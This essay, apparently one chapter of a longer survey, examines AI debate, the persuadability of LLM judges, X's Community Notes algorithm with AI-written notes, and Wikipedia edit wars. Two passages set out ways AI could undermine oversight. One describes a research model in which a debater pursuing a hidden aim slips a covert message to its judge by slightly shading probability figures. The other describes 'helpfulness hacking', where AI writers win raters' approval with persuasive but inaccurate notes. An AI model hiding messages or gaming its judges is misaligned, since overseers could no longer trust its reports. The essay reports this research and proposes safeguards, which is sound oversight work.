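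The same researchers tested AI judges, without human ones, on 184 claims about climate change. The judges' accuracy fell sharply when the adviser was wrong. Debate gave steadier results, although GPT-4o was sensitive to which side spoke first. About four in five of the claims were true, so a judge that accepted every claim would have scored nearly 80%.

AI judges can hold on to a mistaken belief even more firmly than people. Carro and colleagues told some models to adopt a false general belief but to revise it if the debate gave them strong enough reasons. Over the debate, accuracy fell from 13% to 8% for Claude Sonnet 4 and from 17% to 6% for GPT-5.2, but rose from 4% to 20% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models may partly have been following the instruction to keep the belief, so these figures don't show how strongly a model defends its own mistakes.

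### Whether more judges help

A panel might cancel out some of the mistakes that individual judges bring with them. Carro and colleagues sorted 216 people who had read debates into 72 groups of three and took each group's majority verdict. Majorities were right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it. Weighting each vote by the judge's stated confidence gave 65.3%, the best result of any method the study tried with human judges.

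Most of this gain came from the debates. Individual judges in a similar pool were right 61.3% of the time after reading one, so the simple vote added very little. Suppose three judges each have a probability p of being right and make their mistakes independently. Their majority is right with probability

3p² − 2p³

which is 66% if p is 0.61 but only 41% if p is 0.44. A vote exaggerates whichever way the judges already lean. In the experiment, groups in which most members had begun with the correct general belief reached 83.3% after the debate, and groups in which most had begun with the false one reached 41.7%.

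Discussion didn't improve accuracy. When people talked in small groups after the debate, their accuracy stayed at about 62% or 63%. The accuracy of panels of Claude Sonnet 4 copies fell from 49% to 44% when they had to reach a consensus. Members who held a minority view often gave way to the majority, whether or not the majority was right.

Panels of seven AI judges drawn from five different models improved from 58% to 64% through discussion. Those judges also had different personal profiles, so the benefit could have come from either kind of variety. Increasing a panel of identical models from three judges to seven made no reliable difference. A panel needs members who make different mistakes. This is a reason to give extra weight to agreement between people who usually disagree, as the fact-checking programme Community Notes does.

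### Citations that nobody opens

In the COVID-19 debates in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, the debaters attached web addresses to their evidence, but the judges could not see the pages and had to decide from the debaters' arguments alone. This also raises the question of how a citation affects a judge who can't read the source.

Some of the AI judges were instructed to treat evidence as verified if the adviser had highlighted a phrase and given a web address, even though no software had compared the phrase with the page. The advisers had been instructed to write in their own words, so many highlighted phrases probably would have failed an exact-match check.

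People seem to make a similar assumption without any instruction. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025), Yifan Ding and colleagues showed people chatbot answers with zero, one or five citations, some relevant and some random. People trusted answers with citations more, even when the citations were random, but those who checked the citations trusted the answers less. In *Humans or LLMs as the Judge?* (2024), Guiming Hardy Chen and colleagues found that adding fake references to answers could change which answer an AI judge preferred.

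A procedure that displays citations without checking them could therefore be worse than one with no citations, because a dishonest debater would gain credibility even from sources that don't support the claim. Showing the passage itself seems to have the opposite effect. In the document-checking research described earlier, people who saw retrieved passages became less willing to accept an AI system's answers. The judge's screen should show the quoted words with the surrounding text, never just a link.

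### Steering a judge with true statements

Even a judge who reads every passage sees only what the debaters choose to show, in the order they choose. In *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) argue that a debate can end in the right verdict and still serve a purpose the judge doesn't know about. A debater usually has many honest ways to win, and it can pick one that also advances its hidden aim.

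They write the debater's total payoff as

U = Φ + λΨ

Φ measures success at the official task, such as winning the debate. Ψ measures success at the hidden aim, and λ is the weight the debater gives to Ψ. The debater chooses the strategy with the highest U among those that keep Φ above an acceptable level. If several strategies win equally often, the debater chooses the one with the highest Ψ.

Holland and colleagues consider a debater whose hidden aim is to pass the judge information about something outside the debate. The debater reports a long series of probabilities, and its opponent can challenge any of them. The judge tests a challenged figure by sampling and rejects it only if the error exceeds a fixed tolerance. The debater can therefore encode a message by shifting each figure slightly up or down, without ever making an error large enough to lose.

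A single shaded figure conveys almost nothing, but the total amount conveyed can grow in proportion to the number of rounds and to the square of the shading, until the judge has the whole message. If the debater halves the shading to be safer, it needs four times as many rounds to convey the same amount. Holland and colleagues propose having the opponent also look for a steady lean across recent rounds. This reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it, and it gives the judge more work.

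This is a mathematical model with no human or AI judges. It measures what someone could learn from the transcript, not whether the judge's opinion changes. The paper is motivated by the more familiar worry that a selection of true facts can leave a false impression, but it doesn't prove this.

For example, an advocate for AI screening could describe the mammography trial by starting with the higher detection rate, then citing the 44% cut in reading workload, and mentioning the confidence interval for interval cancers last. Every statement would be true and properly sourced. The judge could correctly rule that the 12% reduction is "not established" and still come away thinking that the trial had settled the case for AI screening.

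### Stronger advocates and AI judges

Courts have long faced the risk that the better advocate will win with the weaker case. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, measured how far this happens with AI judges. They argue that a good judge must be open to persuasion, or there is no point in hearing the parties, but should not simply side with whoever argues best.

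The study used 15 appeals that had divided the real judges, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. Four AI models acted as advocates, writing 1,200 arguments in all, for both sides of every case. Twenty AI judges then decided cases in which two different advocates had written the opposing arguments. Some of these judges were the same model with different amounts of reasoning. Sides were assigned at random, so no advocate should have had stronger cases overall. If the choice of advocate made no difference, each would win half the time.

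For a pair of advocates, Suttle and Lillis define a judge's persuadability as

p = |m₁ − m₂| ÷ 2n

where m₁ and m₂ are the numbers of cases each advocate won and n is the number of cases. If one advocate wins 75 cases out of 100, p is 50 ÷ 200, or 0.25. Zero means that the choice of advocate had no effect, and the maximum is 0.5.

Every judge could be persuaded. The stronger advocate won between 58% and 71% of cases on average, depending on the judge. In the most lopsided pairings, it won from 63% to more than 90%.

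Swapping the order of the two sides also changed many verdicts. The steadiest judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, reversed its verdict in 11% of cases, while GPT-5 nano, a small model run with minimal reasoning, did so in 58%. GPT-5 nano had the lowest average persuadability of all the judges, but it changed its answer 82% of the time when given only the argument against it. Apparently, the better advocate didn't sway it more because it couldn't distinguish the better argument from the worse one. Anyone choosing an AI judge should therefore test it with the arguments in both orders and not rely on persuadability alone.

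Stronger advocates might win by finding better legal points, which would be a good reason for a judge to agree with them. To test this, Suttle and Lillis gave all the advocates a summary of the arguments from the real case, which should have closed the gap between stronger and weaker advocates if better points explained it. The gap narrowed for 14 of the 20 judges, but only slightly, and never by a statistically significant amount. When two copies of the same advocate argued against each other and only one had the summary, that copy came out ahead in all eight pairings, again by small margins. Content made some difference, but much of the stronger models' advantage probably came from how they argued.

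The cases had no agreed right answer, so the experiment can't show that better advocates led judges away from the truth. In Khan and colleagues' hidden-story debates, which had a right answer and verified text to argue from, more persuasive debaters made judges more accurate. Persuasive skill seems most dangerous when the evidence is evenly balanced, because little else can decide the case.

In Legal Futures' *Groundbreaking test finds AI judges "too persuadable"*, Suttle also says that a more persuadable decision-maker gives a greater advantage to those who can afford the best advocates. An AI debate can avoid this by using two copies of the same model, as Carro and colleagues did. This equalises the debaters' skill but not the difficulty of their cases, since a subtle truth can be harder to defend than a simple falsehood. The advantage would also return if a company used its best model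 to argue against a regulator's cheaper one.

Human judges are also supposed to bring their own understanding of the law, which helps protect them from being swayed by advocates. Something similar seems to protect the better AI judges. When they heard only one side, GPT-5.1 changed its answer less than 20% of the time, while the open model Qwen3-32B did so in more than 80% of trials. Suttle and Lillis attribute the larger models' resistance partly to their own analysis of the case. Source-grounded adjudication gives up part of this protection because the judge has to put aside its own view of whether the claim is true. A clear passage in the source can make up for that, but an ambiguous one may leave the judge more dependent on the advocates than it would otherwise be.

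### What a narrower question would change

Asking only whether the sources support a claim should help most with plain factual misconceptions. A judge who thinks supersonic airliners never existed would find it hard to read an account of Concorde's passenger service and deny that it supports their existence, even without giving up the belief.

The stolen necklace is a harder case. The story supports the statements that Fiona Duncan's heels mark carpets and that the colonel has large pockets, but before the solution it doesn't identify the thief. A strict judge would rule both accusations "not established", and rhetoric should not change that. The honest debater would then lose along with the dishonest one. That may be acceptable when a supervisor wants proof before acting on an AI system's claim, but it would make the procedure useless for a diagnosis or an investigation, which requires drawing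 a conclusion from clues.

If debaters were allowed to state the missing step, such as "the marks show that Fiona went to the bed", rhetoric could sway the judge again, because the judge would have to decide how plausible that step is.

Prior belief could also affect how much proof a judge demands. A judge may require an explicit statement in the source for a conclusion they dislike, but accept a loose paraphrase for one they like. Researchers could test for this by giving judges pairs of claims with equally strong support, one welcome and one unwelcome, and comparing how often they accept each kind.

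Changing the question does not stop the order of the arguments from affecting the verdict. With AI judges, the procedure can easily correct for this by running every case twice, with the order of the sides reversed, and returning "not established" if the verdicts differ. At the rates Suttle and Lillis measured, this would leave about one case in nine undecided with the most consistent judge and more than half with the least consistent. It would not catch mistakes that the judge makes both times.

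A narrower question may even make framing harder to control. When the judge has less to rule on, more of what the debaters say falls outside the verdict, and nobody has to decide whether it gives a fair picture. Supervisors who read the whole debate will still take in that picture. One precaution is to send them only the ruling and the source passages for and against it, and archive the speeches for anyone who wants to check.

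## How Community Notes combines raters who disagree

Community Notes, the volunteer fact-checking programme on the social network X, ranks contributions by the approval they get from people who usually disagree with each other, not by total approval. Researchers call this bridging. Since September 2025 AI systems have also written notes, but only people may rate them. The programme therefore shows how people judge short, sourced claims by AI outside a laboratory.

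### From post to published note

Twitter, now X, began Community Notes in January 2021 as a small American pilot called Birdwatch, and later opened it to users worldwide. To join, a person must have at least six months of activity on X, a verified phone number and a clean record, according to *From Birdwatch to Community Notes* (2026). Contributors who find a post misleading can write a note to go under it. X limits notes from AI writers to 280 characters and requires each to link to a source.

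Other contributors then rate the note helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful, and can tick tags to explain why. At this stage only contributors can see the note. The algorithm recalculates the note's score as ratings arrive and gives it one of three statuses: Needs More Ratings, Currently Rated Helpful or Currently Rated Not Helpful. Only notes that are Currently Rated Helpful appear under the post for everyone. *Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes* (2026) reports that the programme had collected more than 2.2 million notes and about 184 million ratings by December 2025.

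Raters judge whether a note is helpful, which is a much broader question than whether its source supports it. Community Notes is therefore only partly source-grounded: writers must cite a source, but each rater decides how much the citation matters.

### How the algorithm scores a note

The algorithm turns the three possible ratings into 1, 0.5 and 0, and fits a model to them. Li, De and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, a paper by university researchers and X staff, give the predicted rating of note n by user u as

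predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u·f_n

- μ is the general tendency of all raters to call notes helpful.
- i_u is how generous this particular rater is.
- i_n is how well the note does with raters whatever their views. X uses it as the note's helpfulness score.
- f_u and f_n are the positions of the rater and the note on a scale that runs from one camp to the other. If both are on the same side, their product is positive and the predicted rating goes up. If they are on opposite sides, it goes down.

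The algorithm estimates all these values from the ratings alone, without data on how people vote in elections or what a note says. It chooses the values that best predict how each person rated each note, with a penalty for large values. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives the basic rule for displaying a note, which is that i_n must be above 0.4 and f_n must be between −0.5 and 0.5.

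An invented example shows why a popular note can fail. Suppose that μ is 0.2, that no rater is unusually generous (so i_u is 0), and that the two camps sit at +1 and −1. Ten people from the +1 camp rate the first note, and nine call it helpful. Their average rating is 0.9, so

0.2 + i_n + f_n = 0.9

and i_n and f_n must add up to 0.7. The ratings can't show how to divide that 0.7, because a good note and a merely partisan one would get the same response from this camp. The penalty decides. Li and colleagues explain that the model is built to explain as much as it can by viewpoint. If it penalises i_n five times as heavily as f_n, the best division gives i_n about 0.12 and f_n about 0.58, and the note stays hidden.

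Seven of ten raters like the second note, four of the five in one camp and three of the five in the other. The camp averages are 0.8 and 0.6, which gives an i_n of 0.5 and an f_n of 0.1. X would show this note, although it got fewer favourable ratings than the first. The table also shows two possible outcomes for the first note if ten people from the other camp rated it. The last three rows ignore the penalty, which would change them only slightly.

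| Ratings | i_n | f_n | Shown? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First note: 9 of 10 in one camp, nobody from the other | 0.12 | 0.58 | No |
| Second note: 4 of 5 in one camp, 3 of 5 in the other | 0.50 | 0.10 | Yes |
| First note, after 9 of 10 in the other camp also approve | 0.70 | 0.00 | Yes |
| First note, after only 1 of 10 in the other camp approves | 0.30 | 0.40 | No |

X has added many rules to this core. The programme's documentation (Community Notes, 2025) describes several versions of the model running side by side on different regions and topics. One rule raises the threshold for a note when surprisingly many raters who would not normally be expected to tag it "Incorrect" do so. Another, from February 2025, marks a note "not helpful" if raters on both sides dislike it and at least three people from each side have rated it. Of these rules, the "Incorrect" rule comes closest to testing whether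 a note is true, but the formula itself has no term for whether a note is true or whether its source supports it.

### What cross-party agreement leaves out

The scale the algorithm infers matches real politics. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2026), in *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes*, analysed 1.9 million notes and 135 million ratings. They estimated people's politics in 13 countries from the politicians those people followed on X, and found that the algorithm had picked up the main political divide in every country. In the United States, 95.0% of notes on posts by Republican members of Congress had a negative f_n (the note's position on the scale), and 94.6% of notes on posts by Democrats had a positive one. So a note that passes usually has support from both sides of the political divide.

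Only 11.97% of notes that called a post misleading reached the public. Raters rejected 2.81%, and the other 85.22% never got a conclusive verdict. Truong and colleagues' lower figure of 8.3% covers all notes, including those arguing that a post needs no correction, which aren't meant for display. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that 73% of notes called the post misleading, and dividing 8.3% by 0.73 gives 11.4%, close to the 11.97% above. The share of notes reaching the public peaked in March 2024, at 13.1%, and had fallen to 8.2% by May of the following year.

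The notes that fail are disproportionately about politics. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti compared notes about four elections with all notes from the same weeks.

| Election | Election notes shown | All notes shown |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 2024 | 6.9% | 14.7% |
| United Kingdom, 2024 | 8.2% | 10.9% |
| France, 2024 | 12.8% | 16.8% |
| Germany, 2025 | 8.6% | 11.9% |

By contrast, 39% of notes about scams, fraud and impersonation were published. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti argue that this difference follows from the design, since a system that publishes only what both sides accept will publish least where they disagree most. These numbers don't show how many of the unpublished election notes deserved to appear, and many were probably partisan or wrong.

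Some hidden notes had strong evidence behind them, though. *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (DiResta, 2026) describes a rumour from the Los Angeles mayoral election. Someone took a screenshot of the Associated Press website while it was updating its vote counts, and influencers presented the changing numbers as proof of rigging against the candidate Spencer Pratt. The Associated Press, California's governor and law enforcement officials all disputed this. Several people and AI systems wrote notes, but none of the notes passed.

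A judge asked only whether the cited sources contradicted the rumour could have ruled in minutes. That ruling would still have depended on an earlier decision to admit the Associated Press as a source, which people who believed the rumour might have resisted. Raters who are asked instead whether a correction is "helpful" can reject it without finding anything wrong with it.

Agreement also takes time. In early 2025, notes that succeeded did so a median of 4 hours and 47 minutes after they were written, and 15 hours and 17 minutes after the original post. Most of the delay after the post came before anyone had written the note. De la Fuente, Doctor and Hohlfeld (2025), in comments to Meta's Oversight Board, say that people across the political spectrum seem to trust the programme, but that the features behind this trust also make it slow and weak on polarising subjects.

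Small communities may also have too few raters to reach agreement. *Community Notes* (2025), a comparison of languages, found that raters approved 24.26% of Serbian notes and 16.5% of Turkish ones. Of the 48 languages with fewer than 100 notes, 42 had no approved notes. An AI oversight panel on a specialised subject could face the same shortage of raters.

A published note can disappear if later ratings lower its score. To test why this happens, *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) reran the algorithm without potentially polarised ratings that arrived after a note was published, and the scores of the notes that had disappeared rose substantially. Publication apparently attracts raters with stronger feelings about the subject.

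Incentives for raters may make contested notes rarer still. X gives contributors a public score, called Rating Impact, based on their record as raters. *Auditing the Auditors* (2026) reports that notes on controversial subjects became less likely to reach "helpful" status after X introduced the score. Raters who want a good score have a reason to avoid notes that may never be settled, but the timing alone doesn't prove that this caused the decline.

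### Biased raters and bad-faith raters

Nobody knows which real notes should have passed, so Truong and colleagues ran X's published code on simulated ratings, for which they had set each note's true quality. In an easy case, where 2,000 raters without political camps each rated all 2,000 notes, the algorithm withheld only 1.3% of the good notes.

Real contributors rate only a tiny share of notes. When the simulation copied that pattern, with 20,000 notes and 10,750 honest raters, the algorithm withheld more than 40% of good notes under every condition tested, and more than 80% when raters differed widely in generosity. It was better at keeping bad notes out, and rarely published more than 20% of them. But when the notes were highly polarised, so few good notes got through that nearly 80% of published notes were bad.

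Truong and colleagues also tested dishonest raters and found that a minority of 5% to 20% could suppress the good notes they targeted. When about 12% of raters consistently acted in bad faith, the algorithm published no good notes. These results come from a model of how people rate, so the exact thresholds may not hold on X. But Truong and colleagues cite reports of politically motivated down-rating, and evidence that contributors often take part to correct their ideological opponents.

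Bridging makes it hard for one camp to publish a note alone but easy for one camp to block a note, as the last row of the example shows. This works well if publishing a false claim does more harm than omitting a true one, but badly for notes that criticise someone powerful. If a panel like this reviewed warnings about an AI system, people with an interest in that system could keep a warning hidden by winning over only part of the panel.

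### AI writers with human judges

Li and colleagues proposed the present arrangement in 2025, in which people and AI systems both write notes, all notes go into one pool, and only people rate them. They argued that trust in the programme comes from who judges the notes, not from who drafts them. The arrangement is an unusually realistic case for oversight research because the AI writer can search faster than any rater, the rater often can't tell directly whether the AI is right, and every note comes with a source.

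The arrangement is closer to consultancy than to debate, because nobody is assigned to answer each AI note. Contributors can choose to write a rival note or argue that none is needed. AI writers can't take on the job of answering, because X lets them write only notes that call a post misleading.

AI notes have quickly become a large share of the notes readers see. The Columbia Journalism Review's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (November 2025) reported that eight AI accounts wrote 5% to 10% of the notes shown to the public each day. Indicator, a publication about online deception, found an average of about 23% when it launched its *AI Community Notes tracker* in 2026, and by May it was reporting that eight bots wrote half of the notes. DiResta says the six AI writers that now dominate the programme belong to X. If so, X writes many of the notes and also runs the algorithm that scores them,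 which leaves the volunteers' ratings as the main outside check.

That check has caught some bad errors. The Columbia Journalism Review describes AI notes that treated Donald Trump as a private citizen during his second term, which raters kept off the site. Raters also never approved an AI note claiming that MSNBC's footage of a protest in October 2025 dated from 2017. But the procedure shows drafts to a million volunteers, so a false note can spread without being approved. Screenshots of the MSNBC note did spread, and Senator Ted Cruz repeated its claim in a post he later deleted.

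Two studies comparing AI and human notes seem at first to disagree. In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) built their own AI writer, ran it on X for three months, and used 108,169 ratings to compare its notes with human notes on the same posts. Purnell's *AI Writers on Community Notes* (2026), written for the think tank R Street Institute, covered every AI writer over seven months.

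| | Li and Bakker | Purnell |
|---|---|---|
| AI notes | 1,614, from one writer | 31,464, from 24 writers |
| Human notes | 1,332, on the same posts | 392,451, on all posts |
| AI notes shown | 13.07% | 18.0% |
| Human notes shown | 18.02% | 8.9% |

Most of the contradiction comes from which human notes are counted. An AI writer gets a post only after enough users have flagged it as possibly misleading, so it works on posts that people already care about. Human notes on those posts do well, but Purnell's human average also includes notes on obscure posts that few raters saw. Of the human notes, 17.6% argued that the post was not misleading. Even if none of those notes were shown, excluding them would raise the human rate only from 8.9% to 10.8%, so the choice of posts probably matters more.

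The share of AI notes shown differs too, partly because Li and Bakker tested a single AI writer, while the most productive one in Purnell's data got 23.5% of its notes shown. Li and Bakker's writer also tended to post late, and where a post had both AI and human notes, 66% of the human notes came first. The median AI note got 22 ratings, compared with 51 for a human note, and the algorithm's penalty lowers the scores of notes with few ratings.

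Li and Bakker tried to remove the effect of timing in two ways. They first compared individual ratings on a scale from 0 to 1. AI notes scored about 0.10 higher than human notes among politically neutral and left-leaning raters, but their estimates imply an advantage of only about 0.01 among right-leaning raters. They then recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post. AI notes averaged 0.21 and human notes 0.18. A slightly larger share of AI notes passed, 2.40% against 1.89%, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

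When the same person rated an AI note and a human note on the same post, 71.0% of comparisons were ties. The AI note won 15.8% and the human note 13.2%. Raters in these comparisons therefore preferred this AI writer's notes to human ones, but by much less than Purnell's overall figures suggest.

Purnell also reports that 88.8% of AI notes with a final verdict succeeded, compared with 68.5% of human notes. Only about a fifth of AI notes and an eighth of human notes received a final verdict, so we can't infer much about the rest from these rates. For oversight, a more useful measure is how many human ratings the programme needed per published note, which was 304 for AI notes and 908 for human ones. Some of this difference must also come from the choice of posts, but AI writers at least don't seem to waste more of raters' time than people do.

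### What the raters are judging

Approval from both camps could mean that a note is true, that its source supports it, or only that it sounds fair. Raters' tags give some idea of which reason applies. Li and Bakker compared the tags on AI and human notes under the same posts. The first two rows below come from raters who found a note at least somewhat helpful, and the others from raters who found it unhelpful or only somewhat helpful.

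| Tag | AI notes | Human notes |
|---|---|---|
| Good sources | 58.2% | 51.2% |
| Unbiased language | 48.3% | 45.5% |
| Missing or unreliable sources | 21.8% | 26.5% |
| Irrelevant sources | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| Incorrect | 24.0% | 22.6% |
| Argumentative or biased | 15.4% | 22.3% |
| Note not needed | 36.6% | 25.7% |

As far as the tags show, raters preferred the AI notes for their more reputable sources and more neutral tone, and didn't find them any more accurate. The AI notes did no better on "Irrelevant sources", the tag closest to judging whether the sources support the note, and the small gap on "Incorrect" could be chance.

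The sources in AI notes did have better reputations. Media Bias/Fact Check, a site that rates publishers, gave the outlets in AI notes an average of 3.48 out of 5 for factual reporting, compared with 3.21 for those in human notes. But it had ratings for only 57.9% of the links in AI notes and 38.4% of those in human notes. Human writers cited other posts on X in 18.7% of their notes, compared with 4.2% for the AI writer. A rater can see from the link that a source is Reuters rather than an anonymous account, but has to open the article to find out whether it supports the note, and tags don't record whether anyone did.

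Citing good sources doesn't reliably make opposing raters agree either. *Request a Note* (2025) found that notes citing high-quality sites tended to get more polarised ratings, while notes citing politically unbiased sites got less polarised ones. These are only correlations, and people may cite their best sources on the most divisive posts. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found a strong correlation (0.74) between contributors' politics and those of the news outlets they cite, so some raters may be reacting to the outlet's name.

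Raters also consider whether a note is needed. In Purnell's data, half of the "not helpful" ratings on AI notes included the tag "note not needed", compared with 31.9% for "incorrect". One AI note correctly explained where a meme character came from, under a post that was only making a joke. A judge ruling only on whether sources supported that note would be right to pass it. A procedure should record separately whether a note was needed, because a single "helpful" score can't show whether it failed on support or on need.

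Approval can still be related to truth. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti cite earlier research in which the notes chosen by the algorithm agreed closely with professional fact-checkers. But that research covered notes written by people, most of whom could not test thousands of phrasings to see which ones raters like, as an AI writer can.

### Writing to please the raters

Li and colleagues described this danger before the first AI note appeared. An AI system that aims for high helpfulness scores could learn to write persuasive, neutral-sounding notes that are inaccurate, which they call "helpfulness hacking". They add that a more capable system could assemble what looks like solid evidence for nearly any claim. Helpfulness hacking is a form of judge hacking, which means winning verdicts by exploiting a judge's predictable errors rather than by being right.

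Bridging protects against errors that divide the camps, because a note that flatters one side annoys the other, but it doesn't protect against errors that both sides make. If left and right both trust a calm tone and a row of familiar links, a false note with those features gets a high i_n. AI notes already have more of these features than human notes do. Li and Bakker's AI writer produced longer notes with more links, and raters complained less often that they were biased.

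The programme already rewards AI writers for pleasing the raters, even if no company trains a model on the ratings. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026) explain in *Community-driven API and AI writer design for openly scaling Community Notes* that X allows an AI writer more notes if more of its earlier ones succeeded. This is sensible because raters have limited time, but it also means that the writers raters like best produce a growing share of the notes, whatever the reason raters like them. X also lets developers get a draft evaluated before submitting it. Li and Bakker used X's automated score to filter out opinionated phrasing, and told their search model to look for sources across the political spectrum so that more people would accept the notes. Both steps probably made the notes better, but a developer with worse motives could use them just as easily.

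Since February 2026, raters have also helped shape the text of notes. In X's Collaborative Notes, an AI system drafts a note when a contributor requests one. Other contributors rate it and suggest changes, and the system decides whether a new version is an improvement, according to Engadget's *X's latest Community Notes experiment allows AI to write the first draft*. Suggestions can correct mistakes, but the system can also learn from them which true details to leave out to avoid an argument. Li and colleagues also worried about this, and expected notes to drift towards a bland style they call "optimally inoffensive".

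One proposal is to help raters by having AI systems debate a note and its sources. This would add an opponent, which the current system lacks, but it would also take more of the raters' time, and they already have too little for most notes to get a verdict.

A cheaper safeguard would be for X to show a random sample of raters the note beside the passage it cites, and ask only whether the passage supports the note. The same formula could combine their answers. Trained annotators usually agree on such judgements, so the opposing camps might disagree less about support than about whether a note is "helpful", and X might then show more true notes on elections. Nobody seems to have tried this, and partisans might disagree about support too.

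The answers would also show whether AI writers are learning to please raters. If the writers' approval ratings rose from month to month while the share of their notes with real support stayed the same or fell, the raters would be rewarding something other than evidence. X would need people who check sources for a living to review part of the sample, because the raters' judgements about support could be wrong in the same way as their ratings.

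## How Wikipedia settles disputes under advocacy and edit wars

When the two camps on Community Notes disagree about a note, X leaves it unpublished. Wikipedia's editors can't avoid a subject so easily, because they share one article on it and readers see whatever it currently contains. They have to agree on a text or keep undoing one another's changes. Wikipedia has a long procedure for such disputes, and its public records show how well that procedure resists people determined to get their version accepted.

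### One article through the procedure

Wikipedia's editors disagreed for years about homeopathy, a form of alternative medicine that uses extremely diluted substances. Sverrir Steinsson, who studied why some editors left Wikipedia, read the arguments on the article's discussion page, or talk page. One camp wanted to report what advocates and critics each say, present sceptical studies as opinion, and include replies from homeopathic organisations. The other wanted to rely on scientific studies and state their conclusion as fact.

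A dispute like this can pass through seven steps.

| Step | What happens | What the decision concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Edit | Someone changes the text | Sources and wording |
| Reversal | Another editor restores the earlier version | Sources and wording |
| Talk page | Editors look for a text they can all accept | Sources and wording |
| Three-revert limit | Administrators can block anyone who reverses changes to a page more than three times in 24 hours | Conduct |
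| Outside comment | Editors who have not taken part give their views, often over 30 days | Sources and wording |
| Page protection | Administrators lock the page against new editors, or against almost everyone | Conduct |
| Arbitration | An elected committee examines how individual editors have behaved and can ban them | Conduct |

Undoing another editor's change, called a revert, need not be hostile. *Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia* (2018) cites a popular essay advising editors to make bold changes, revert those they find unacceptable, and then discuss them. New text can be reverted even if it cites a source. On the day of Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2025, an editor added to Elon Musk's biography that he "appeared to perform a Nazi salute", citing The Jerusalem Post. Another editor removed the sentence two minutes later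 under Wikipedia's stricter rules for unflattering claims about living people.

While editors argue on the talk page, the article normally goes back to the text it had before the dispute. On the homeopathy page, editors more sympathetic to homeopathy questioned the use of New York Times and Washington Post reports, and their opponents objected to anything from homeopathic organisations.

The three-revert limit dates from 2004 and reportedly halved the number of reverts. It applies regardless of who is right, so an editor who restores an accurate, well-sourced sentence for the fourth time in a day still breaks it. It also favours the larger side, because four editors can make twelve reverts a day within the limit, while a lone opponent can make only three. Steinsson argues that this put editors who defended fringe ideas at growing risk of sanctions as their numbers fell.

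The Arbitration Committee, a panel of 15 volunteers elected by other editors, is the last resort. It doesn't decide what an article should contain, but its rulings affect content by helping determine which editors remain. In a 2006 case on pseudoscience, the committee mainly sanctioned editors who were more lenient towards such ideas. According to Skepchick's *Study*, a blog post about Steinsson's research, the homeopathy article reported by 2013 that scientists regarded the treatment as a sham. In 2015 editors changed the text to "Homeopathy is a pseudoscience", with no attribution.

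As a dispute gets worse, Wikipedia's decisions shift from evaluating sources to evaluating editors' conduct. A volunteer with no medical training may be unable to judge a trial of a homeopathic remedy, but can count reverts and notice when an editor misquotes a paper.

### Measuring edit wars

An edit war is a series of mutual reverts by editors who disagree. Yasseri, Sumi and colleagues (2012), in *Dynamics of conflicts in Wikipedia*, searched for edit wars in the history of the English edition up to January 2010. Their software detected when an article returned to exactly the text it had before someone's edit, and recorded who had reverted whom. They kept only pairs of editors who had reverted each other, and gave each article a score:

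M = E × Σ min(N₁, N₂)

E is the number of editors who took part in mutual reverts. For each pair, N₁ and N₂ are the two editors' edit counts on the article, and the smaller count goes into the sum. Vandals seldom last long enough to make many edits, so fights with them add little. The sum leaves out the highest-scoring pair so that a feud between two people doesn't count as a war.

Suppose four editors have made 300, 200, 120 and 2 edits to an article. The first has exchanged reverts with the second and third, and the second with the fourth. Each pair's score is the smaller of its two edit counts, so the three pairs score 200, 120 and 2. Without the highest score, the sum is 122. Multiplying that by the number of editors, 4, gives an M of 488. After comparing values of M with human judgements, Yasseri and colleagues called an article controversial if its M was above 1,000.

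About 12,000 articles passed that threshold, and fewer than 100 scored above a million. Yasseri and colleagues put the controversial share at less than 1% of the edition's 3.2 million articles. But most of those articles were very short or had fewer than 100 edits, so editors had had little chance to fight over them. Among the roughly 230,000 longer and busier articles, about 5% were controversial.

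In many articles, a few editors do most of the fighting, with five pairs accounting for more than half of the score. Banning them could calm these articles, but it would not work on the most contested ones, where new editors keep replacing those who leave.

### How the wars end

Yasseri and colleagues also tracked how each article's score grew with edits. In some controversial articles the score levelled off, which they interpreted as consensus. In others it kept climbing, and a few articles alternated between edit wars and calm. Some articles with high scores reached consensus, but those above about a million were all in endless edit wars. Agreement could also be temporary, and in a sample of 44 articles on solid facts, fighting resumed about every 1,300 edits.

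A level score shows that people have stopped fighting, but not why. When the researchers read a selection of talk pages, they found that debates seldom ended on their merits. More often they ended through "outside intervention, sheer exhaustion, or the evident numerical dominance of one group", and the most active participants rarely changed their minds. These observations give some support to Sanger's claim that the site's idea of consensus is "an institutional fiction" that hides dissent.

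Discussion doesn't reliably calm a dispute. In the English edition, articles with longer talk pages tend to have higher conflict scores (a correlation of 0.54), while editors of the Hungarian edition mostly revert each other without discussion. Formal help often produces no result. Of the 2,520 cases that editors took to the English edition's dispute resolution noticeboard up to mid-2020, 237 succeeded and 149 failed. Volunteers closed the other 2,134, or 85%, without a result, often because the editors had not tried other steps first.

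### Whether slant wears off

If people usually stop arguing because they are tired or outnumbered, the surviving text could still be one-sided. Shane Greenstein and Feng Zhu tested this on articles about American politics, using an index of phrases that one party's members of Congress use more often than the other's, such as "civil rights" for Democrats and "border security" for Republicans. An article's slant is the direction its phrases lean, and its bias is how far they lean.

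Greenstein and Zhu (2012), in *Collective Intelligence and Neutral Point of View*, applied the index to 28,382 articles. Articles with more contributors were more neutral, but most attracted few contributors and kept roughly the slant they started with. Wikipedia's political coverage leaned Democratic in its early years and later moved close to the centre. The Signpost's *Recent research* (2023) attributes the shift mainly to new articles that leaned Republican. The average can therefore look neutral while individual articles remain slanted.

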